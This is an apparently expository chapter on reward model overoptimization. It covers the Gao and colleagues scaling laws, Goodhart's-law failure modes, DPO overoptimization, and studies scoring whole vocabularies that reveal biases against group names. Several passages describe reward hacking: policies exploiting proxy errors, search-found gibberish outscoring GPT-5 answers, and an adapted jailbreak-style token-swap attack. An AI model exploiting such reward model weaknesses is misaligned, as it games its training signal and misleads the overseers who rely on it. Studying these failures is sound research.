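One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The policy wrote many answers, and a proxy with 12 million parameters scored them. Among the first 10, the top scorer was the correct answer, "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so a higher gold score doesn't always mean a more correct answer. Results for single prompts vary erratically, and regular patterns appear only in averages over many prompts.

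### Two laws for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from the number of responses:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000, this is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats, so d is 2.43. The researchers shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled them to a standard deviation of 1. Two formulas then fitted the average gold reward R:

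best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

For both methods, α reflects how fast the gold reward rises, and β reflects how strongly further optimization reduces the gains. Their values differ between the methods and from one proxy to another.

The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward peaks at α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The gold reward is back to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, and the whole gain is gone at d = 5. Here is the same curve in terms of the number of responses:

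| Responses drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Sixteen responses are enough for about four-fifths of the possible gain. After its peak, the gain falls slowly because each additional nat takes nearly three times as many responses. With these values, the whole gain would be lost at d = 5, but nobody would get there through best-of-n because it would take about 200 billion responses.

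Reinforcement learning can go much further. The slope of its curve is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gold reward peaks there, at a height of β times d, and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, which are also made-up values, the reward peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72 and is back to zero at d = 7.39. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where it gives an infinite slope, as the researchers point out. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. In this example, a run twice as long as the ideal one would therefore end near d = 5.44, where the gold reward has dropped to 0.83.

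The best evidence for the best-of-n law is that it held beyond the data used to choose it. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, the gold reward followed the predicted curve.

The laws can't be used to compare the two methods directly by distance, because reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for the same improvement. This is partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither reward. At equal proxy scores, the methods' curves looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

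### What moves the peak

With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 comparisons, larger proxies led to a higher peak gold reward, and β fell smoothly as proxy size increased. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, so larger proxies helped only by slowing the decline.

More data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same examples didn't help. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons left the loss at 0.684, close to the 0.693 expected from chance, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

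Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward rose roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. Plain log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

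Their theory also helps to explain the shape of the earlier laws. In a simplified model where gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain from optimization is at most:

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence that the developers allow, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to the prompt. When data are plentiful, K is the smaller quantity and the limit is σ√2 times d, which rises in a straight line with d like the αd term in both laws. When data are scarce, the information in the comparisons sets the limit, and moving the policy further can't raise it. Developers should therefore let K grow only as the logarithm of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues tested this with best-of-n and an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing responses. They trained no policy and used no human labels.

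Policy size had little effect on the distance at which gold reward peaked, though a larger policy might be expected to find a proxy's weak points sooner. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this finding rests on only two sizes, and newer evidence is mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using judges that read two stories and name the better one. With judges that reason in writing first, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and a 4-billion one at about step 320, while the smallest policies were still near their best when the measurements ended at around step 460.

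In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL distance but didn't measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty worked like stopping the training early, in that it can keep a policy from going past the peak in gold reward but didn't make that peak higher. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

### Why the top scorer disappoints

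Overoptimization is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of four ways this can happen. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, requires only that the measure be noisy.

Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus a random error that has nothing to do with the response's quality. If both follow normal distributions with an average of zero, the expected gold reward of a response with proxy score s is:

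expected gold reward = s × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the gold rewards and the errors have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so only half the apparent gain is real. If we draw 1,000 responses and keep the one with the highest proxy score, that score will on average be about 4.6 standard deviations of the gold reward above the mean, but the response's gold reward will be only about 2.3 above it. The difference is error that happened to raise the response's score. Selecting by gold reward instead would have found a response at about 3.2.

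This happens to any judge with imperfect information. If an orchestra auditions 200 violinists and hires the one who played best, the new player will probably turn out a little worse than the audition suggested, even if the panel judges well. The panel could correct for this by moving every mark closer to the average. The marks would then be accurate on average, but if the auditions were all equally unreliable, the same violinist would still win.

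Noise of this kind can't explain a fall in gold reward. In the formula, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold reward, so searching harder brings smaller and smaller gains but never a loss. Random label errors also seem fairly harmless. When Aouad and colleagues made the gold model's choices random in the way the Bradley–Terry model describes, about a third of the labels changed, but the peak gold reward still grew with data in roughly the same pattern.

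### Errors where the data were thin

The gold reward can fall only if the errors get worse as the search goes on. A hard enough search will find rare, enormous errors, like the one-in-a-thousand quirk described earlier. If these errors are equally common on good and bad responses, the gold reward of the selected responses will sink back toward the average. Under both laws, it eventually drops below its starting point, which requires the enormous errors to occur mainly on worse-than-average responses.

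Reward models are likely to make such errors on responses unlike any in their training data, where no comparison has corrected them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart. For example, Gao and colleagues suggest that a proxy trained on answers where longer was always better may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where extra words help. They expect extremal Goodhart to be the main cause of the β term, and so of the fall, while noise lowers α. This is an interpretation, since they didn't measure the two effects separately, but it explains why larger proxies have a smaller β. A proxy with a better model of what makes answers good should go wrong less quickly as responses become less like its training data.

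Causal Goodhart, which is harder to distinguish from noise, involves cues that correlate with quality but don't cause it. If informative answers tend to be long, selecting for length can reward padding, which wastes effort much as selecting for noise does. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought the models they studied in 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that the laws might not hold for more capable ones.

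If thin data cause the fall, new labels should help, since people can judge the kinds of response that the policy has started to write. Gao and colleagues calculated how much. Suppose a team divides the distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement learning law becomes:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

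The extra βd log k comes entirely from the term attributed to unfamiliar responses, so retraining doesn't reduce the losses from noise. In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, splitting the distance to the peak into two stages would add 0.94 to the gold reward, and four stages would add 1.88. Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount, so each further stage adds less than the one before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization but brings diminishing gains. The formula can't hold for very many stages, because each stage would then be very short, and the law it is based on fails at very short distances.

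### Which failure counts against understanding

When a reward model's top-scoring answer disappoints because of noise in the scores, that is little evidence about whether the model understands preferences. The orchestra's panel can judge violin playing very well and still overrate a lucky audition. But if the panel gave its highest mark to a candidate who spent ten minutes tuning, we would doubt that it was judging the music at all. The tornado answer is the second kind of mistake, because someone who understood the riddle wouldn't choose it over the sponge, however many answers they read.

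The proxy that favored the tornado was tiny, but much better reward models also fail under search. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, report that nonsense found by search averaged up to 43.8 from a top-ranked reward model, compared with 17.5 for answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 and −3.4 for random strings. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a gap of 26 points would mean that fewer than one person in a hundred billion would choose GPT-5's answer over the nonsense. (Their summary of the 2022 experiment says that larger reward models and more training data make overoptimization worse. The original found the reverse.)

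The reward model correctly gives random strings a low score, so it doesn't fail on everything unfamiliar. A defender could add that people have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and that nobody takes an illusion as proof that a person can't see. A standard reward model also has to output a number for every text, including texts about which its training data contain no useful evidence.

This defense answers the claim that reward models understand nothing, but it is less convincing as support for the claim that they understand what people want. A person looking at an illusion misjudges a length or a color, but doesn't mistake gibberish for the best answer. The reward model seems to have learned which features go with good answers among the kinds of answers it usually scores, but not what makes them good, at least not well enough to give a low score when that quality is missing. On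 the four tests set out earlier, it can predict unseen choices well and still fail when a search looks for answers it scores highly. β falls as proxies grow, which suggests that the failure is a matter of degree and that larger models understand more.

The 2022 curves are only indirect evidence about human preference. A falling gold reward shows that the two reward models' scores have diverged, but the larger model may also be wrong on unfamiliar responses. Both models were built on GPT-3, and if they share some errors, the gold reward could stay high for responses that people would dislike. Human approval could then start to fall earlier than the curves suggest. The design also leaves out the difference between what labelers choose and what they want. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, for example, a robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball, and the people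 watching approved.

### Accurate judges that teach badly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can be worse to train with than a less accurate one, so overoptimization is not the only problem. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a policy usually writes one of three apologies, and a reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Even if the order is correct, the scores are so close to their average that training hardly changes the policy.

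Razin's team measured these gaps by the variance of the scores across the responses a policy is likely to produce. They proved a lower bound on the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so it grows tenfold if the variance drops by a factor of 1,000.

To test the idea, they treated an existing reward model as the ground truth and used several others to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. One of these kept the ground truth's ranking exactly but squeezed the scores together, so it had 100% accuracy but a variance of only 0.11. Training with it raised the ground-truth reward more slowly than training with reward models that had variances of around 0.6 but ranked the policy's own responses correctly only about two-thirds of the time. In the first couple of rounds, training with one imperfect reward model raised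 the ground-truth reward more than training with the ground truth did. After one round, improvement in the ground-truth reward was strongly correlated with variance (0.83) but not with accuracy on the policy's own responses (−0.28). A measure that combined variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94.

Accuracy still matters in longer training. The imperfect reward models stopped helping sooner, and the ground-truth reward could then fall. Best-of-n depends only on how responses are ranked, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model for one policy wasn't always the best for another, so no single ranking of reward models works for every policy. Their result suggests that a policy's improvement is an unreliable measure of what its reward model understands. The policy may improve slowly because the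 reward model distinguishes poorly between responses, or because it ranks them correctly but gives them scores too close together for the policy to learn from.

Story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues also found that more accurate judges were not always better trainers. Judges that reasoned in writing before choosing agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold model on a fixed set of stories, but judges that gave only a verdict trained policies to a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate test, a judge taken partway through its training, at 79.2% accuracy, was a better trainer than the same judge at 82.3%. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were already bigger than the policy.

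These results depend heavily on the gold model, which was trained on Reddit votes. When a different judge compared the best stories from the two kinds of training, those from verdict-only training won 42 of 80 comparisons, too close to half to show which kind was better. In one setting, 94% of the stories from its best policy began with the same line. The gold model rated that policy highly, but someone who read a few dozen of its stories might not.

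### When the policy is its own scorer

The experiments so far use a reward model separate from the policy, but some widely used methods do not. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the policy's own probabilities give each response an implied score of β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], the same expression as the KL penalty described earlier. (This β sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the β in the laws above.) Suppose training has made the frank apology four times as likely as before and the evasive one half as likely. With β = 0.1, the gap between their implied scores is 0.1 × log 8, or 0.21, so the policy in effect predicts that 55 people in 100 would choose the frank one. Training adjusts the policy until such predictions fit the recorded choices.

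Overoptimization also occurs with direct alignment algorithms such as DPO, which don't optimize a policy against a fixed reward model. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries with DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 compare the results with summaries from the dataset. As policies moved further from the starting policy, their win rate rose and then fell. When the penalty for moving away was weak, policies were often at their best after only a quarter of the training data. The 2022 law for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, although a formula of the best-of-n type fitted them about as well. The largest model was less prone to overoptimization than the smallest.

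Their explanation again involves sparse data. Suppose a dataset contains only two comparisons, and one person chose A over B while the other chose B over A. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy has changed the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. The loss is therefore equally low whether the policy keeps both fairly likely or makes both very unlikely and moves nearly all its probability to C, a response nobody has compared with anything. Real datasets cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses, so training can shift probability to ones outside the dataset without increasing the loss.

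In DPO, one network is both scorer and policy, so training changes both at once. The 2022 experiments kept the two separate. The researchers increased optimization pressure by drawing more responses or running PPO for more steps, but the proxy stayed frozen. It would have given the tornado answer the same score of 0.90 if the policy had written no other answer. This separation means a remedy can leave the scorer unchanged. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a more pessimistic way of choosing among the n responses, without modifying the reward model. The proxy received no information about the gold reward after its own training ended, so it could not adjust when the gold reward fell. It kept giving the same scores while training made the policy more likely to produce responses that the proxy overrated.

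## Ten open reward models asked to name the greatest thing ever

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can expose a reward model's mistakes only in the responses that a policy happens to write. If answers are limited to one token, a program can score and rank every possible answer. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, using ten open reward models and the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

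### Scoring the whole vocabulary

A language model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, which include words in many languages, pieces of words, emoji and fragments of computer code. Google's Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens and Meta's Llama 3 about 128,000. Scoring one answer takes a single pass through the network, so it is practical to score every one-token answer. There are too many two-token answers to score them all, since Gemma's vocabulary allows about 65 billion.

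With a complete list, researchers don't have to guess where a reward model might go wrong. The reward model also scores each token as a finished answer. When Christian and colleagues looked instead at the probabilities that Gemma's text-writing models gave to the first token of a reply, words such as "The" and "A" ranked near the top of many lists, because they can begin almost any sentence. Single tokens also leave out some distractions of longer text, such as length and a confident tone, which sway reward models according to *One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues.

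A ranking of tokens can't show how a model would score a paragraph about love, or why one word scores higher than another. The question also has no correct answer, although few people would choose a fragment of code over "love".

The ten models came from the public leaderboard of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Nine were in the top twenty, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. Four were based on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. No major AI laboratory had openly released a reward model at the time, so the results concern models from smaller developers and academic groups.

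### Where the models agreed and disagreed

Some form of "love" ranked first in eight of the ten models. (A capital letter or a leading space makes a separate token, so the same word can appear several times.) "LIFE" and "freedom" ranked first in the other two. Any of these would be a sensible answer, and the models' rankings were all positively correlated.

The differences are clearest in two models that one developer, known as Ray2333, trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope". It also gave a high score to "sonder", the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, and its top twenty included "opportunity", "discovery" and "experience".

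The Llama-based and Gemma-based models disagree about which word most people would choose, but neither predicts an overwhelming majority. In the Llama-based model, "freedom" scored 3.36 and the highest-scoring spelling of "love" 3.25, so by the Bradley–Terry rule about 53 people in 100 would choose "freedom". In the Gemma-based model, "love" scored at least 4.56 and "freedom" no more than 3.86, so at most 33 in 100 would choose "freedom".

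Their lowest scores differed more. Words for violence, slurs and profanities filled the bottom of the Gemma-based model's list, while fragments of code dominated the bottom of the other model's. Christian and colleagues suggest that the first pattern reflects training for harmlessness and the second reflects training for helpfulness. But both models were trained on the same preference data, so the data alone can't explain why a different pattern is stronger in each.

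The researchers also looked for what makes two models' rankings similar. Sharing a base model accounted for 27% of the variation on its own. Closeness on the leaderboard was a much stronger predictor, and the two factors together accounted for 80%. These factors are hard to separate with only ten models, because three of the four Gemma-based models were also the three highest on the leaderboard.

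### Reversing the question

In all ten models, most tokens had low scores and a few scored far higher. Using a psychological word list that rates emotional tone from −5 to 5, Christian and colleagues found that scores rose more steeply with tone among positive words than among negative words in eight of the ten models. A sensible human judge might produce a similar pattern, since the question has a few good answers and thousands that are about equally useless.

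As answers to a question about the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher than positive ones. On average, the scores now separated negative words more finely than positive ones, although this held for only five of the ten models individually. The scores therefore depend on the question, not just on how pleasant a word is.

The two rankings weren't exact opposites. Code fragments scored low on both questions, and a few answers, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored high on both. That isn't necessarily a flaw, since "depends" is a fair reply to either question.

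Christian and colleagues compare these results with an experiment on choosing between two vacations, one with striking attractions and striking drawbacks and the other ordinary in every way. People tend to pick the striking one both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel. The researchers worry that always asking labelers for the better response leaves a reward model insensitive to differences among bad responses, which matter for safety. The Bradley–Terry loss treats "A is better" and "B is worse" the same, so any difference between asking for the better response and asking for the worse one must come from what people notice when they answer.

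Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which explains part of the effect. After the researchers controlled for emotional tone, the effect remained in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". They suspect that the scores partly reflect the base model's knowledge of which words are likely. Part of the effect could also reflect human preference, since an ordinary word may be a better one-word answer than an obscure one.

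### Comparison with a public ranking

To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two entries drawn from Wikipedia they rank higher. The site had collected 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users, covering about 7,500 things, people and concepts. The researchers had each model score these entries as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

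They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Agreement between a model and the website's users averaged 0.29, so they ordered about 64% of pairs the same way. Individual models ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. Agreement was lower among the hundred entries that people ranked worst (0.08) than among the hundred they ranked best (0.19).

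People ranked "Universe" first, while the models placed it around 320th on average, still in the top 5%. The gap was larger for "Human sexual activity", which people ranked 45th and the models ranked about 5,900th on average. People ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most models placed it well above the bottom. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but another ranked "Sports bra" first, and another *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and mathematics.

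The website's users aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models didn't. They also aren't the people whose choices trained the models. An average of 0.29 is hard to judge without knowing how closely two separate groups of people would agree on the same list.

The models agreed much more with one another (average τ of 0.55) than with the users. Shared training data could be one reason, since at least five of the ten had learned from preference pairs collected by the developer Skywork. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of about 82,000 pairs, of which people labeled only 17% and ArmoRM, another of the ten reward models, labeled 73%. The models' agreement is therefore weaker evidence about human preference than agreement among ten independently trained models would be.

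### Words that name groups of people

The most troubling low scores went to words for groups of people. In Ray2333's Llama-based model, a term for gay people ranked second from last among about 128,000 tokens, below thousands of meaningless fragments of code. Terms for Black people were near the bottom of the Gemma-based model's list, among slurs and words for violent crimes. On the EloEverything list, users ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average.

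The low scores for these groups fit a penalty for mentioning a group at all better than a learned judgment that the groups are bad. If the models had learned that, the groups' names should have scored well as answers to the question about the worst thing ever, and many did not. When the researchers added each token's scores for "best" and "worst", most of the twenty lowest totals in the Gemma-based model belonged to ethnic, religious or sexual groups, including whites and Germans as well as Jews, Asians and Africans. The penalty is appropriate when somebody names a group as the worst thing ever, but it also pushes group names below gibberish as answers to the question about the greatest thing ever.

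Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training caused the penalty. Suppose many comparisons set an abusive response about a minority against a polite refusal. People choose the refusal, and the network can lower its loss by giving low scores either to abuse or to the minority's name, which would be a spurious cue. The researchers note that hate-speech detectors have made the same mistake with words such as "Muslim" and "mosque", which appeared too often in their toxic examples and too rarely in ordinary ones.

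Part of Skywork's data fits this explanation. For harmful prompts, Liu and colleagues marked refusals as preferred and compliant responses as rejected. Results from Gemma's base models offer some further support. When Christian and colleagues added up the probabilities that these text-writing models gave to each word as the best and the worst thing, taboo words and slurs did not cluster at the bottom of the ranking, which suggests that the penalty arose during preference training and not before it. Still, the researchers didn't test the explanation by changing the training data, and they say that poor documentation makes it hard to trace a model's behavior to its source.

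Biases also appear when reward models score answers to longer questions. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven other open models on multiple-choice questions. In one, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the question asks who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell, unless the text adds a confession. Elle found stereotyped choices across such questions, but they differed from model to model. The models were more consistent in which demographic groups' opinions they matched. Elle ranked the groups by how closely each model's scores fitted the groups' answers to opinion surveys, and the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67.

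### Agency, communion and the choice of base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" in one pair of models could be a coincidence. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether it holds more generally in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used the same ten models with 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They also used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into two broad groups, agency words about individual goals, such as "success" and "ability", and communion words about relationships, such as "friends" and "family".

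On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked words of agency higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words of communion higher. On the negative questions, both differences reversed. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread around them) were between 0.40 and 0.43. If both groups of rankings followed bell curves, a d of 0.4 would mean that a random ranking from one group would be higher than one from the other about 61% of the time.

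Llama-based models leaned toward words of agency, like "freedom", only relative to Gemma-based models. Both had more words of communion, like "love", among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged 5 words of communion and none of agency, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

The researchers found further differences using a dictionary of moral terms. On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed the same when the question was about the worst thing, so the models may give certain words higher scores whatever the question. The differences for agency and communion reversed, which makes a difference in values more plausible there.

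To find the source of the differences, Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the language models themselves, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, assigned to 82 nouns from the dictionary as answers to the same questions. The same differences appeared in the versions that Meta and Google had trained to follow instructions and in the earlier versions that had only learned to predict text, so the leaning was present before anyone made a reward model.

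### A reward hidden in two sets of probabilities

The researchers also expressed the difference between the two language models as a reward. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an ideal outcome, which multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

As before, π₀ is the starting policy and β is the strength of the penalty. Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward that would turn π₀ into π:

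r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + c(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect their order. (Christian and colleagues define β as the reciprocal of ours in their first equation, which would put 1/β in front of the logarithm and change only the scale.) DPO uses the same log ratio to compare a policy with the model it started from. Here π₀ can be Gemma and π can be Llama, although nobody trained one from the other. The formula then gives the reward that would have made Gemma answer like Llama.

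The log ratio alone can give too much weight to tokens that neither model would ever write. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 2% and Llama gives it 40%, the log ratio is log 20, or 3.0. A scrap of code with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama has a log ratio of 6.9. The researchers therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. "Freedom" then scores 0.21 × 3.0, or 0.63, while the code scores almost zero. If "Love" falls from 50% under Gemma to 10% under Llama, it scores 0.30 × (−1.6), or −0.48.

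These probabilities are invented, but the real result was similar. For Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion, "Freedom" ranked first among the more than 85,000 tokens in both vocabularies, and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark. The researchers repeated this for 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap generally grew with model size.

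To check the measure, they trained a version of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". All ten ranked highest when they compared it with the original. This shows that the measure can detect a known change in what a model writes, but not that either base model is a good judge of responses. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin et al., 2026) investigates why rewards computed from a language model's probabilities generalize worse than those from a reward model with its own scoring layer.

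### How far preference data narrows the gap

The ten public models differ in many ways besides their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-following versions of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). Within each comparison, both models learned from the same pairs with the same settings and the Bradley–Terry loss. One comparison used about 77,000 pairs from Skywork. Others used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from a separate collection, Unified Feedback.

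In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint and shrank over the next few as each model moved toward the other. Words such as "choice" rose in the Gemma-based model, while "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell. Words such as "families" and "marriages" rose in the Llama-based one, while "accuracy" fell. The gap stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training and remained at the end.

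The amount of data mattered much more than its source. The researchers estimate that overcoming the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned toward communion even more strongly than those built on Gemma, and their gap from the Llama-based models persisted with the largest dataset.

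A large gap also remained between Gemma- and Llama-based models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve the network's ability to write text, and it may also preserve the base model's leanings. Ray2333's two models were trained this way, so they may differ more over "love" and "freedom" than they would after ordinary training.

The controlled runs trained small added sets of weights and left the original ones fixed, and changing every weight might remove more of the leaning. Even the largest run used few pairs by recent standards. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports training on 26 million, about 245 times as many. The leaning might disappear at that scale, but these experiments can't show whether it would.

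### One word in place of five hundred

The average response in the dataset that Liu and colleagues describe is 527 tokens long. The largest component makes up 73% of the pairs, and about half of that component is mathematics and another 14% is coding. A one-word reply to a question about the greatest thing ever is very different from most of what these models learned to score. "Love" and "freedom" may never have appeared as rival answers in the training data.

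To find out whether similar patterns appear in longer answers, Christian and colleagues tested Ray2333's Gemma-based model with a method adapted from one that other researchers had developed to defeat chatbots' safety training. The method starts with a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps some of them to raise or lower the score. One answer to "What is the best thing ever?" included the words "authentic Love" and ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" It scored 9.68, about twice the score of the best single tokens for the original question. Strings of broken code scored as low as −17.

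Love still scored high and code still scored low. But the high-scoring answer was barely grammatical, and the method can miss better ones because it checks only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. The researchers also didn't use it to retest their findings on framing or human rankings. Even these strings are far from ordinary chatbot replies, so the experiments are better evidence of how the models behave on unfamiliar inputs than of how they score everyday text.

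### Prior knowledge or a failure to learn

If two reward models trained on the same choices give different scores, something other than those choices must influence the scores. For agency and communion, the evidence suggests that this influence comes from the base models. One can see this as a failure to learn what people prefer, or as a reasonable use of prior knowledge where the data provide little information.

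The preference for one answer over another may reflect prior knowledge from the base model. A reward model must score every text, so when the comparisons don't show whether people would choose "love" or "freedom", something else has to determine the gap between their scores. The base model is a reasonable source because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Neither answer is foolish, and the base model's effect shrinks with more data, as it should if the reward model is relying on prior knowledge.

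Gemma and Llama supply different prior knowledge. If 53 people in 100 would choose "freedom" over "love", a model that predicts 33 or fewer is wrong about them, however reasonable its starting point. A forecaster with no evidence would ideally predict about 50 and admit to being unsure. A reward model outputs only a number, which doesn't show whether it is based on thousands of choices or none. The data did provide some evidence, since they moved both models toward each other before the gap stopped shrinking.

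For "love" and "freedom", prior knowledge seems the better explanation, though it gives developers little reason to trust the score. Developers could test this directly by collecting people's choices between one-word answers and adding them to the training data. If a few hundred comparisons closed the gap, the earlier data was probably just uninformative, but if thousands didn't, the base model would be interfering with learning.

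A lack of data is a poor explanation for the low scores given to names of groups, because those scores seem to have arisen during preference training. If the suspected cause is right, the models learned a real pattern in the recorded choices but applied it where people's reasons for those choices didn't hold. People reject abuse because it is abusive, and that reason doesn't apply to the name of the group it targets.

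### A leaning without an aim

These leanings are called "values", but a model can have them without wanting anything. Under the working definition, a system has an appetite only if it chooses what it does because of the outcome. A network can score "Love" highly as an answer to the question without representing any future with more love in it. When the question changes to the worst thing ever, the word's score falls, as expected if the score measures how well an answer fits.

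The implicit reward formula produces a reward for any two sets of probabilities, so it doesn't by itself reveal a hidden goal in the base models. Suppose one weather forecaster gives rain a 20% chance and another gives it 40%. Applied from the first forecast to the second, the formula gives rain a positive reward, though neither forecaster wants rain. In the same way, "Freedom" can have a high implicit reward just because Llama is more likely than Gemma to write it.

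A bias in the scores could still affect other systems. A policy trained against a Gemma-based reward model might come to write more about friendship and less about achievement. Christian and colleagues expect effects of this kind, but they measured only scores and probabilities and trained no policies. Even if the policy changed this way, the reward model would have supplied a biased prediction without aiming at the result. Neither study tested whether a reward model's scores depend on how they will be used.

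## Five recent reward models tested for reliance on length, confidence and flattery

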